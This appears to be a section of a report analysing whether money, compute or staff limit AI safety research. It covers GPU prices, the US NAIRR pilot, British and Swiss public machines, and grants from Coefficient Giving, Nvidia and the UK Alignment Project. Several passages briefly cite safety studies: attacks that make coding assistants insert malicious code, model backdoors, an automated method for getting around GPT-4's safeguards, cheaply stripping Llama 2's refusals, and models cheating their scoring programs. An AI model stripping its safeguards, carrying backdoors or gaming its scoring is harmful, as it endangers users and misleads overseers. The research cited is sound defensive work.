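Some companies responded to the shortage by buying chips, as many universities already do, but chips have also become more expensive. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that can run or fine-tune fairly large models, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025. The New Indian Express reports that the price rose to $13,250 earlier in 2026 and then to $16,000. A department with $100,000 could have bought 11 cards at launch and can now buy six. The tight supply of memory chips is part of the cause, and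 the research firm TrendForce expects it to last through 2027, so prices may not fall soon.

Buying a GPU can still make sense because rents have risen too. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* gives a typical rent of $1.46 an hour for an RTX PRO 6000 in mid-November. At that rate, a $16,000 card costs as much as 15 months of continuous rental, or 30 months of rental at half-time use. This excludes electricity, staff and the rest of the computer.

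The case for buying larger machines may be stronger than it was in 2024. IntuitionLabs puts the price of a server with eight B200s at $400,000–500,000. At Silicon Data's November price, renting eight B200s would cost $450,000, the midpoint of that range, in about 11 months. In Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 figures, rent for eight A100s took about 18 months to reach the purchase price. That rent was for a five-year reservation, which one would expect to be cheaper than hourly rental. But when Silicon Data (2026) launched its estimates of future rents in April, it found that long contracts were hardly cheaper than on-demand rental and sometimes cost more, because buyers were paying for certainty.

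Universities that bought their machines before the increases are in a good position because their running costs don't depend on rental prices. Replacing an hour on an A100 they own would now cost $1.64. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* describes a university in north-western China that charges 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, 38% less than a commercial platform, though SMM attributes such gaps partly to subsidies. A university without a cluster now needs several hundred thousand dollars upfront to start one.

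### Higher prices and missing chips

When GPU rents rise, a grant buys less compute. With $150,000, a group could get about 75,000 H100-hours at January's price but only 48,000 at November's. Getting 75,000 hours at November's price would take a grant of about $233,000, so the shortage is still one of money. Buyers may eventually get some protection from futures on GPU rents, which would let them lock in a price. The exchange operators CME and ICE plan to list these futures, but Newcomer reported in November that regulators had not yet approved them.

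By late 2026, the rise in chip rents had not made coding agents or paid model queries more expensive for groups that pay by the token. Parekh found that Anthropic's token prices fell 49% from late August while B200 rents rose 48%. Silicon Data's index of token prices fell from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens between 14 and 21 November, though the index also falls when customers switch to cheaper models.

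Compute is a constraint separate from money only when a larger grant would not buy the chips, and price indexes cannot measure how often that happens. The share of orders that suppliers refuse and the time customers wait would be more useful figures. SemiAnalysis' round of calls in the spring is the closest thing to a count.

Even then, a safety funder could sign one large contract on behalf of many research groups, as an alternative to a government computer. Digital Today reports that the investment firm General Catalyst was working on a shared pool of GPUs for the companies it backs and negotiating with cloud suppliers on their behalf. Microsoft's minimum of 1,000 chips would give 125 groups eight each.

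## Programme records: national computing resources

Governments also pool chips for many research groups, but researchers get time on them by writing a proposal. The fullest records come from the United States, where the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combines government supercomputers with computing time, AI models and software that companies donate. Successful applicants receive an allocation (a fixed amount of time or credit on one or more of these systems) but no money.

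### How a researcher gets time

Everyone who uses an allocation must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, 2026). *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* (Antypas, 2024) lists universities, nonprofits, public agencies, and start-ups with federal grants as eligible. Few of the systems require American citizenship, but applicants need an institutional email address, which excludes independent safety researchers who live on grants unless an organisation hosts them. The Oxford researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* could not have used the machines either.

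The applicant writes up to three pages on the goal, the method, the team and the computing required. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, train people to write these proposals, and their main advice is to show the arithmetic. In an example they rate as excellent, a team asks for 50,000 GPU-hours. It has already trained its model once in about 500 hours on A100 chips, and it plans 200 more runs, half of them on another type of chip. A weaker example asks for the equivalent of 72,000 A100-hours and mentions earlier experiments of 500 to 2,000 hours, but never explains how these add up to the total. (Even the trainers let a slip through. Another of their excellent examples asks for $16,000 worth of queries to an OpenAI model, though its own figures come to $16,500.)

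Requiring detailed plans suits researchers who know what they will run. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, report that much AI research is too exploratory for that, because the results of one experiment determine the next. The AI and computing specialists at their workshop wanted reviewers to approve research themes instead.

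At least two reviewers read each full proposal. A committee with members from every provider then assigns the successful proposals to machines, and may change the number of hours. The providers include Anthropic and OpenAI, so a researcher who wants to look for faults in their models may have to show the companies her plan. She can avoid this by requesting only government machines, but then she can't get credits for the models she wants to test. Researchers must also make their results public, which could be a problem for a group that discovers how to get dangerous instructions out of a model.

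Applicants who need less, or who can't yet estimate what they need, can make a start-up request.

| | Full request | Start-up request |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Up to three pages | Online form, with an optional page |
| Decision | Within three months | Within two weeks |
| Time to use the award | 12 months | Up to three months |
| Systems | One or more | One |

Setting up access after a full award takes another one to three weeks. In the worst case, a researcher waits almost four months, about as long as an Anthropic fellowship lasts. A start-up award suits a fellow, or a student with a new idea, much better.

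An allocation on a shared machine usually lets a researcher submit jobs to a queue rather than reserving chips for them. Scheduling software starts each job when enough chips are free. Gil and Jha found that AI researchers distrusted such queues because conference deadlines are frequent and a result that arrives a week late may have to wait for the next conference. Some groups preferred to own a few chips they could always use.

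Nvidia's donation to NAIRR instead gave each project sole use of at least four DGX servers for at least a month. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 23,000 GPU-hours, enough to train both *Deep Ignorance* models if the GPUs were H100s.

The researcher also has to get her code running on an unfamiliar machine. According to Gil and Jha, national machines are hard enough to learn that many academics don't think they are worth the trouble, and the centres update their software more slowly than AI researchers would like. Vista, which has more H100-class chips than any other system on NAIRR's list, pairs each GPU with an Arm processor, so programs built for the more common Intel and AMD processors may need rebuilding.

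The overhead is the same for large and small projects, but large projects benefit more. A free allocation would save the researcher described in the cost section 12% of her budget if she pretrains two small models, and 51% if she pretrains two of the *Deep Ignorance* size. The larger project needs about 24,300 H100-hours, which is close to the 50,000 GPU-hours in the model proposal if one H100 does the work of two A100s.

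In both versions, someone else has to pay the researcher. Antypas states that the pilot does not fund its users' research, and applicants are supposed to be ready to start immediately. NAIRR therefore mostly helps people who already have salaries or grants. It can't relieve a shortage of researchers, except by making existing researchers more productive.

### From a $2.6 billion plan to an operations centre

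In 2020 Congress called for a task force to study how a national AI resource could work. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) described the resource as an investment that would encourage innovation and advance trustworthy AI. The task force recommended that Congress commit $2.6 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Of that, $2.25 billion, the figure Gelles and colleagues mention, was for computing, data and other resources.

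NAIRR began on a much smaller scale. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic computing research, launched a two-year pilot in January 2024. It paid for part of the pilot from existing budgets and relied on partners to donate the rest. About 1,000 people answered an early request for information on what researchers needed. One wrote, "Our main barrier is access to compute", and another said that a group just starting to use AI needed a lot of guidance.

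NSF's first call for proposals asked mainly for projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and put health, the environment, education and other fields second. By September 2025 the research call had six focus areas. One combined AI methods for scientific discovery with work to improve "interpretability, security and trust", and the others included automation, simulation and workforce training. Interpretability research still fits the call, but it now competes on equal terms with projects that use AI to design materials.

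The pilot grew quickly. Antypas's *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) reported 350 approved projects in April 2025. In September 2026, NSF reported more than 800 research projects, while the San Diego Supercomputer Center's announcement, Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (2026), reported about 900 research teams and educators. The figure of 900 is probably higher because it includes people who used NAIRR for teaching. Neither 2026 figure shows how much computing anyone received, since a class using online notebooks and a team with 50,000 GPU-hours each count once.

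The pilot was due to end in January 2026. NSF kept it going and in September announced $35 million over five years for a permanent Operations Center, which San Diego runs with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will build a single website for applications, coordinate the providers and support users. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids to run the centre, rules out spending the award on research projects, the main computing hardware or competitions to choose new machines.

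The award adds no chips, and at $7 million a year it would pay for 28 researchers at $250,000 each. It may still add more research than the same sum spent on chips if the centre's staff can get new users running in days. Gil and Jha describe graduate students who spend their time repairing failed machines and upgrading software, which teaches them little and delays their research. The LessWrong proposal for a shared safety cluster rested on much the same argument.

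Free computing also doesn't protect a project from losing its grant. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that NSF began terminating large numbers of grants in April 2025, including some for research on detecting deepfakes (fake images and recordings made with AI). NAIRR's first awards had also covered deepfake detection. It isn't known whether any of the same teams lost their grants, but a team that did would have had computing without the staff to use it.

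### How much computing there is

In 2024 CSET estimated that the pilot's first six systems could together do as many calculations per second as about 5,000 H100s. Most researchers could use far less than this, because one old supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of the capacity and accepted only projects that expected to need at least a fifth of the machine, about 5,500 of its GPUs. Summit was also due to close that October. The other five systems together were equivalent to roughly 625 H100s.

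The machines also served other sciences. CSET put the computing allocated to AI projects at 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, excluding some hours not tied to a particular machine. All six systems running at full speed could have done that in under ten days. That equals about 1.2 million H100-hours, worth $3.5 million at $3 an hour.

The newer machines suit AI much better. By January 2026, the list of government-supported systems in Dahan and colleagues included about 1,360 H100-class chips and 870 A100s. NAIRR projects get only part of that capacity. The clearest figure is for Delta and DeltaAI, two machines in Illinois to which NSF added chips for the pilot. According to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*, they provide NAIRR projects with the equivalent of 2.6 million A100-hours a year, enough for 52 requests of 50,000 hours each. At the November rental price of $1.64 an hour,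 that time is worth about $4.3 million. This is less than the yearly cost of the Operations Center, though the centre will serve every other system as well.

Although these amounts are small compared with the chips that AI companies own, they are large relative to the safety field. If each of the world's 600 or so full-time technical safety researchers used 20,000 H100-hours a year, as each member of the hypothetical team does, they would need 12 million hours in total. About 1,370 H100s running all year would supply that, almost exactly the number of H100-class chips on NAIRR's list. Some of the 600 work at companies with their own chips, and theorists need hardly any computing. A programme of NAIRR's size could therefore meet most of the field's present demand, apart from the very largest training runs, if it gave safety research priority.

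Whether a public centre can supply a chip-hour more cheaply than the market depends on how much of the time its chips are in use. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes a new state supercomputer in Utah with 264 H200s, the result of a five-year, $50 million partnership. If that sum covers all costs and the chips run constantly, an H200-hour costs $4.32. If they run two thirds of the time, it costs about $6.50, the rental price in Ornn's index in late November. Renting would have been cheaper at January's much lower prices.

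Donated computing is less dependable. NSF's list of pledges to the pilot from companies and charities includes about $57 million in contributions with a stated dollar value. More than half of that came from Nvidia, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud. By September 2025 the training slides listed DGX Cloud, Amazon and Google as "on pause", and they still did in January 2026. Researchers who were relying on one of those three had to choose another provider or wait.

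### Requests, refusals and waiting

Demand for computing time exceeded supply at first. The first call drew more than 150 requests, and in May 2024 the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the first 35 awards. Fewer than a quarter of applicants had succeeded by then, though others may have received time later.

The odds of approval improved as NSF added machines and partners. By April 2025 the pilot had received just over 600 requests and approved 350. Excluding the first call, it had approved about 315 of 450, or 70%, and the final rate may be higher because some requests were probably still under review. NSF's approval rate for grant proposals is 19%, so computing was much easier to get than a grant.

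The number of projects awarded computing time does not establish that money was the scarcer resource. An allocation costs the provider far less than a typical grant, and applicants may ask only for what they expect to get. The matching committee can also award fewer hours than requested. A team that asked for 50,000 GPU-hours and got 10,000 counts as a success, although it may have had to drop most of its experiments. Comparing hours requested with hours awarded would be a better measure than counting projects.

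The refusals also don't include people who never applied. Gil and Jha report that many AI researchers don't know about the national machines, and that others are uncomfortable competing for time on them.

There is some evidence of unused capacity. In April 2025, Antypas reported that 80% of the partners' resources were in use. The other fifth may have been software or models that nobody wanted, rather than idle chips. Unused capacity is consistent with her lessons from the first year, which include a need for faster and more interactive ways to use computing, and consortia for the largest projects. She also described demand as high, which can be true while some resources go unused if researchers want particular chips at particular times and the pilot offers something else.

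Waiting times are harder to find. ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates time on national machines to researchers in every science, handles some of the systems that NAIRR uses. ACCESS's *EC+ Quarterly Meeting Notes* record staff saying that waits for each machine varied from week to week. Staff thought they had the data to work out how long new users take to run their first job, but had not yet presented the results. That figure would show how much of a free allocation's value researchers lose before they can use it.

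### How much goes to safety research

NAIRR publishes the title and summary of every project, so someone could count how many concern safety, but no one seems to have published a count. Three shorter lists give a rough idea. Here, a project counts as safety research if it studies how AI models could cause harm, how people could attack them, or what happens inside them. A medical project that merely uses a reliable model does not count, nor does a test of whether AI can untie knots.

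Atkins and colleagues list eight NAIRR awards connected with the University of Utah. One, on detecting misalignment and making language models robust, clearly counts as AI safety research. Another, on whether compressing language models makes them less accurate or more biased, is borderline. The other six are on topics including blood disorders, computer simulations and AI education.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects, two of which count as AI safety research. In one, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make coding assistants insert malicious code. The other is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers examine and alter the internal workings of very large models. Antypas' 2025 slides show four projects, including one on removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

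The three lists contain 15 different projects, of which four count as safety research, or five with the borderline case. The same proportion of all 800 projects would be more than 200. That is probably too high, because NSF chose its examples to interest the public and had reason to include work on trust and security. The Utah list was not chosen this way, and one of its eight projects is on safety, which would mean 100 of the 800. But eight projects from one university are too few for a precise estimate, and the true number could be a few dozen.

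Counting projects may also understate how much NAIRR supports interpretability research. The Deep Inference Fabric is one project, but many groups can use it to study open-weight models that are too large for their own machines. Its users don't each have to find the chips, load the model and keep it running. For this kind of research, a shared service may be a better use of public chips than many separate allocations.

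Very little of the pilot was reserved for safety research. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, which was less than 2% of the pledges stated in dollars. Anthropic's offer of Claude access for ten researchers was for work on climate change.

### Britain's machines, and Switzerland's

Britain has put more of its public AI computing into one machine than the United States has. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened with two supercomputers: Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with about 1,000 Intel GPUs. Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, has four times as many H100-class chips as all the systems on NAIRR's January 2026 list combined. In early 2025 the government said it would expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030.

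In 2023 the British government also promised priority access to its national computing resources to the AI safety team that became the AI Security Institute. NAIRR's early preference for trustworthy AI helped outside applicants in a competition, whereas the British priority helps the institute's own staff and the groups it chooses to work with, such as those in its Alignment Project, which offers computing with its grants. A university group without such a link has to apply alongside everyone else.

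If all 600 technical safety researchers worked in Britain and each needed 20,000 hours, a quarter of Isambard-AI would be enough. The number of chips therefore doesn't seem to limit safety research on AIRR. More depends on how much computing time the government gives to safety, and on whether researchers have the salaries and engineers to use it.

Swiss universities used the country's Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 Grace Hopper chips, to train Apertus, an open language model released in 2025 along with its training data. Dividing the same computing time among hundreds of groups would have supported many small experiments, but no single group could have trained such a model. Safety researchers who want to trace a large model's behaviour to its training data can now study Apertus, but they still lack the chips to change the data and train it again.

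### Who gets the time

Allen and Taufer found that researchers at R1 universities, the US universities that do the most research, made up about 71% of users of national systems from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. The figures cover all sciences and mostly predate NAIRR.

On these figures, the average R1 user got only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere. The concentration therefore comes mainly from who becomes a user, and making awards more equal in size would do little to reduce it. It may also be fair, because R1 universities employ many of the people who need a supercomputer. Without knowing what share of them R1 universities employ, we can't tell whether 71% is too high.

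R1 universities also differ widely in how much they spend on computing research. According to Allen and Taufer, those in states that receive extra help to compete for NSF money spend a median of $6.1 million a year, compared with $14.9 million for those in other states. A department with the smaller budget probably has fewer engineers and less staff time to help with applications.

Such differences are why Gelles and colleagues warn that free computing could widen inequalities. The groups best able to use 50,000 GPU-hours already have data, trained students and someone who has run large jobs before. NAIRR's rules reward these advantages, since reviewers ask whether the team has worked at a similar scale. The question is a sensible way to avoid wasting chips, but a group that has never had many will struggle to answer it well.

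Start-up awards are meant to let a group learn a machine and measure how long its experiments take, so that it can cite the results in a full request. ACCESS has similar tiers. It approves small requests quickly and sends large ones to competitive review. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, and NAIRR has reached all 50 states.

Those totals show that the programmes are open to almost anyone, though a state counts as reached if one professor at its largest university has an allocation. The Louisiana team that studied attacks on coding assistants works in a state that receives extra help from NSF, but the start-up award that NSF chose to describe, for the knot-untying test, went to Cornell, a rich university with a long record in computing.

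Small awards probably bring in some new users, because they remove most of the delay and paperwork. It is unknown whether these users go on to do research they couldn't otherwise have done. NAIRR could find out fairly easily by publishing how many start-up applicants had never used a national machine before, and how many later won a full allocation. It would also help to know how many gave up because they had nobody to set up the software. Part of an engineer's salary would have helped those groups more than the computing hours.

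## Funding records: grants and computing reserved for safety research

AI safety research has had far more funding since 2024, which provides a rough test of whether money was the binding constraint. If it was, removing that constraint should have exposed the next one.

### What ran short when the money grew

The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

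A billion dollars is about $900,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025. Yearly spending will be lower because many commitments last several years. For example, Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will receive over $70 million across two years, and Epoch AI $68 million across three. Even so, funding has grown faster than the number of people in the field.

Coefficient says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. Grantmakers must find projects, question applicants and judge whether their plans are sound. A Coefficient staff member has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate safety grants.

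The best evidence that a shortage of grantmakers was limiting funding comes from Coefficient's hiring. Its technical safety team tripled in about a year, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. A staff member reported that impact per dollar stayed about the same. This suggests that good projects had been waiting for someone to assess them, because the later grants should have looked worse if good projects had been running out. However, the staff were judging their own choices, and most of the projects had not had time to produce results.

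Applicants can't easily tell a shortage of grantmakers from a shortage of money. Suppose a researcher asks for $300,000 and waits nine months because nobody is free to read her proposal. She would say in a survey that she lacks funding, even though the funder is short of grantmakers, not money. Coefficient has also shortened its investigations. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he founded to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

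Grantmakers are hard to hire. Coefficient's staff say in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they extended a job application deadline because too few people had applied. Recruiting notices tend to make the job sound important, but extending the deadline is at least something the employer did, not just an opinion.

Coefficient also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which matches what employers told MATS Research. This claim, too, comes from an appeal for people to join the field.

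Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to plan larger budgets for compute and higher salaries. As the theory section explained, a group that can buy both freely should spend extra money on both, so this advice is what one would expect if these groups had been short of money in general and had learned to ask for little. But Coefficient doesn't say how to divide the extra money between the two, and with a billion dollars to commit, it has its own reasons to want bigger proposals.

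### A grant that depends on hiring and compute

Coefficient's largest safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines alignment theory with experiments and hopes to automate much of both. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and compute needs. Coefficient therefore did not have to decide in advance how far people or compute would limit the organisation.

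Resolution will buy tokens for AI agents and GPUs for small and medium experiments, but it plans no large training runs. Cash suits this plan because a supercomputer allocation can't be used to buy tokens from a company's private model. Resolution also intends to pay its staff well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer, though without matching the shares that AI companies give their employees.

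At its launch, Resolution was aiming for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If each cost $310,000 a year, like the equipped researchers in the invented team, 80 would cost $24.8 million a year and the base grant would last more than four years. But if its early work succeeds, Resolution wants to be ready to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million, largely because automated research uses so many tokens. While it is starting up, it needs experienced people more urgently than compute, but that could reverse if the agents become good enough.

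The founders also say that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money, and admit that they may worsen it by recruiting from the same group. They don't plan to hire researchers who still need much mentoring.

This limits how much research higher pay can add. If Resolution raises salaries by 20% and hires ten people from other safety nonprofits, the field has the same number of researchers and a larger wage bill. The field gains only if those ten do better work together than they did separately, which is Resolution's argument for a large organisation. Hiring from AI companies would add people to independent research, and Coefficient is trying to persuade company staff to start their own projects.

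Some of the money may also buy model access. Resolution predicts that companies will demand strong security before they share unreleased models. One large organisation can spread the cost of that security over many projects, though companies could still refuse to share their models.

Another nonprofit, FAR.AI, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes four uses for it: growing from 15 researchers to more than 30, starting a governance team, supporting over 20 fellows a year, and running more events. The list does not include compute. Compute may be part of the research budget, since an organisation that doubles its research staff usually needs more chips, but FAR.AI evidently thought of the expansion mainly in terms of people.

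### Totals that shouldn't be added together

Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to Coefficient's $351 million could count some money twice, because Coefficient is one of FAR.AI's funders. Some of Resolution's base grant could also be counted twice, because it includes a small budget for grants to others.

Even for one funder in one year, the total depends on which grants are counted. Coefficient's 2025 grants from its technical safety team totaled $140 million, or $351 million with security and fieldbuilding included. The published grants from its two most relevant funds add up to about $400 million, but those funds have a wider scope.

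The largest pledge came in March 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $1 billion in grants over the following year. The total is a poor guide to safety funding because the money is for health and life science as well as for reducing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The foundation's predecessor gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, so the foundation too has to build a staff, beginning with an executive director to oversee the grants.

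### Researchers who are still short of money

Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation's success rate for proposals fell from 26% to 19%, and that it made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year. If both figures count the same grants, the number of proposals rose by about 9%, so most of the fall in the success rate came from fewer grants. A professor who submits one proposal a year could expect to wait a little under four years for a success at the old rate, and over five at the new one.

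These rates cover every science, and safety researchers may do better or worse than average. In computing, the gains have gone to departments that already had money. Allen and Taufer compare research spending at American computing departments that award doctorates. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles stayed almost flat. An NSF programme that helped new professors outside the leading research universities is currently inactive.

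The shortage of grantmakers can leave applicants for small grants without money. Suppose a $50,000 grant takes a fifth as long to assess as a $20 million grant. A grantmaker then awards 80 times as much money per hour by assessing the larger one, so a funder with plenty of money and few staff has good reason to put large grants first. Most of Coefficient's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI safety, were made in 2026. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution could have paid for 3,200 grants of $50,000, but assessing those would have taken far longer than the six weeks between Resolution's first conversation and its grant.

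Coefficient usually finds projects through its own research rather than open applications, and this approach favours people its staff already know or can easily find. It expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones.

By early 2025 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, had stopped funding several categories of work, including research on digital sentience and organisations associated with the rationalist community. Coefficient has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar it spends from Good Ventures. If so, those projects still lacked money at a time when the best-known groups had enough.

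### Free chips for safety projects

Some funders give safety researchers computing time instead of cash. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has the longest record of doing so, and offers outside researchers a free cluster and a support team. The cluster had 256 A100 chips in 2025, according to the Center's *Compute Cluster*, and has since shrunk to 80. Running all year, 80 chips supply about 700,000 A100-hours, worth $1.15 million at November's rental price. The original 256 could supply 2.2 million hours, not far below the 2.6 million that Delta and DeltaAI offer to NAIRR projects in all fields.

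Demand for the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster exceeded supply. The centre's application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, now closed, gave priority to professors because capacity was limited. In 2025 the centre accepted new outside users only if they already had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, so they needed funding before they could get computing time. But the excess demand doesn't show that compute was the binding constraint, because people will request almost anything useful if it is free.

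The cluster's rules suit small and medium experiments. The Center for AI Safety stops jobs after 48 hours unless its staff approve a longer run, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. The time limit would hardly affect someone fine-tuning a small model for half an hour. But training Pythia-1B, which took 18 days on four A100s, would require 36 A100s to finish in 48 hours, nearly half of the present cluster, even if adding chips caused no loss of speed.

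The centre lists more than 50 papers and projects that used the cluster, and names 16 professors among the people it supported. The projects include a lie detector for language models and an automated method for getting around the safeguards of GPT-4 and other systems. That is respectable output for a cluster of that size, but some of these projects might have gone ahead without it. According to one paper, a few hundred dollars were enough to remove almost all of Llama 2's refusals to follow harmful instructions. The researchers surely used more compute on earlier attempts, but many university groups could have afforded that much.

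A grant can also pay for a cluster directly. Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios* records that Open Philanthropy gave an outside organisation $1.44 million over three years to build and maintain one for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy counted this as an ordinary grant, but the researchers received computing time, so totals for safety grants include some in-kind support.

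In August 2026 Thinking Machines, an AI company that had recently released its own open-weight models, offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety projects on open-weight models. The credits are for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The maximum is about the cost of 11 training runs like DeepScaleR's, which is generous for a student, but the credits can't be used to pay wages.

Credits for one service also affect what people study. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics such as safeguards that survive further training, models that learn to cheat their scoring programs, and better filters for hazardous text, the method behind *Deep Ignorance*. The list is explicitly open to other ideas, but the Tinker credits are for fine-tuning. A researcher can use them to test what a model learns from text that a filter lets through, but not to pretrain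 one model with the filter and one without, the experiment that made *Deep Ignorance* expensive.

### What $250 million of computing would mean

In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, far more than any earlier gift of computing reserved for safety. The number of computing hours this provides depends on the chip and the price.

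| Price per chip-hour | Hours a year | Chips running all year |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.74 (completed rentals, October) | 18.2 million | 2,083 |
| H100 at $3.53 (median advertised rate, October) | 14.2 million | 1,617 |
| B200 at $6.94 (Silicon Data, November) | 7.2 million | 822 |

At the lowest price, the pledge would buy 20,000 H100-hours a year for each of 912 researchers. About 600 people worldwide did technical safety research full-time in 2025, and only some of them live in Britain. If 150 did, each could have about 120,000 hours a year, twice what an Anthropic fellow's compute budget would buy.

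On these figures, the pledge could leave many British groups short of people rather than chips. The pledge pays for no researchers, while $50 million a year in cash would support 161 equipped researchers at $310,000 each. Existing researchers could use much of the computing time for larger experiments, more repeats and open-weight coding agents. Repeating *Deep Ignorance* with models ten times the size, trained on the same amount of text, would take about 226,000 H100-hours, or just over 1% of one year's supply, but few groups have the engineers to do it.

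Nvidia has not settled which cloud companies will supply the chips, how the systems will work or what the commercial terms will be. It says most of the computing will go to Britain's wider safety and security community. The rest will support Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD, led by Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London. Nvidia has not published the size of each share, how researchers outside those institutions would apply, or who would choose between proposals. Carrillo (2026) reports in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that Imperial had given no details by late October of the projects or departments that would benefit.

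The amount of computing that the $250 million provides also depends on the hourly price Nvidia assigns to it. If Nvidia uses the $12.29 an hour that the most expensive clouds charge for an H100, $50 million buys only 4.1 million hours. A fixed dollar amount also buys less time if rental prices rise. Researchers also need to know whether they can reserve 64 connected chips for a month or will have to wait in a queue.

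Nvidia has its own interests in the arrangement. It will pay British cloud companies that run on its chips, and the planned research includes work with its own software for containing AI agents. This doesn't necessarily make the research less useful, but studies that need another company's chips might be harder to support. Nvidia's donated cloud time for NAIRR was "on pause" by September 2025, so a group would be unwise to hire engineers based on the pledge alone.

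### Money and compute in one programme

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, offered cash and computing together. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. (Resolution's founders, some of whom helped run the project, call it a £30 million programme. Business Today converts £27 million to $34 million, but at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's own $7.5 million it is about $36 million.)

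UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI invited full proposals from 101 applicants and funded 60, about 7.5% of all applicants and a much lower success rate than the NSF's. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, but 41 had passed the first selection. Funding those 41 at the average award of £450,000 would have cost another £18 million.

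Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's explanation that its contribution simply raised the number of vetted projects the fund could support, so the fund had found more good projects than it could pay for. In the same period, Coefficient was short of staff to assess projects, so what was scarce differed even between funders.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government also offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, or about £83,000 per project if all 60 shared them equally. That would buy 30,000 to 40,000 H100-hours at typical rental prices, but only about 9,000 on the most expensive clouds. If the credits were in addition to the £27 million, they made up less than a sixth of the total, so the designers apparently expected most projects to need cash more than computing. Recipients could also get API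 credits and advice from the institute's researchers.

UK AISI does not say how much of the applicants' budgets was for cash and how much was for computing. The awards span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and the three projects it describes have very different needs. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study incentives and rules for AI systems, which should take little computing. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a more predictable way of training models, and will have to train some at a useful size. The nonprofit LawZero is building an AI system that judges how reliable its information is, which may need more computing than either of the other projects.

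The mixture of subjects is only weak evidence that alignment researchers need little compute, because a fund that asks economists and mathematicians for ideas will get proposals suited to their fields. OpenAI said that AI companies are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing, and that independent teams can explore theoretical and conceptual ideas. An applicant who accepted that division of labour wouldn't have asked for 50,000 GPU-hours, even if she could have used them well.

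A full breakdown of requests still wouldn't show how applicants would trade cash against computing credits. If credits come on top of cash, an applicant gives up nothing by requesting them. The fund would learn more by giving each applicant a single budget to divide between the two.

In February, UK AISI planned to open another round in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without explaining the change, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Irving and several colleagues from the team that ran the project had left by then to start Resolution. The fund had hundreds of applicants, and it may have stopped partly because these staff left. It may also have spent its money.

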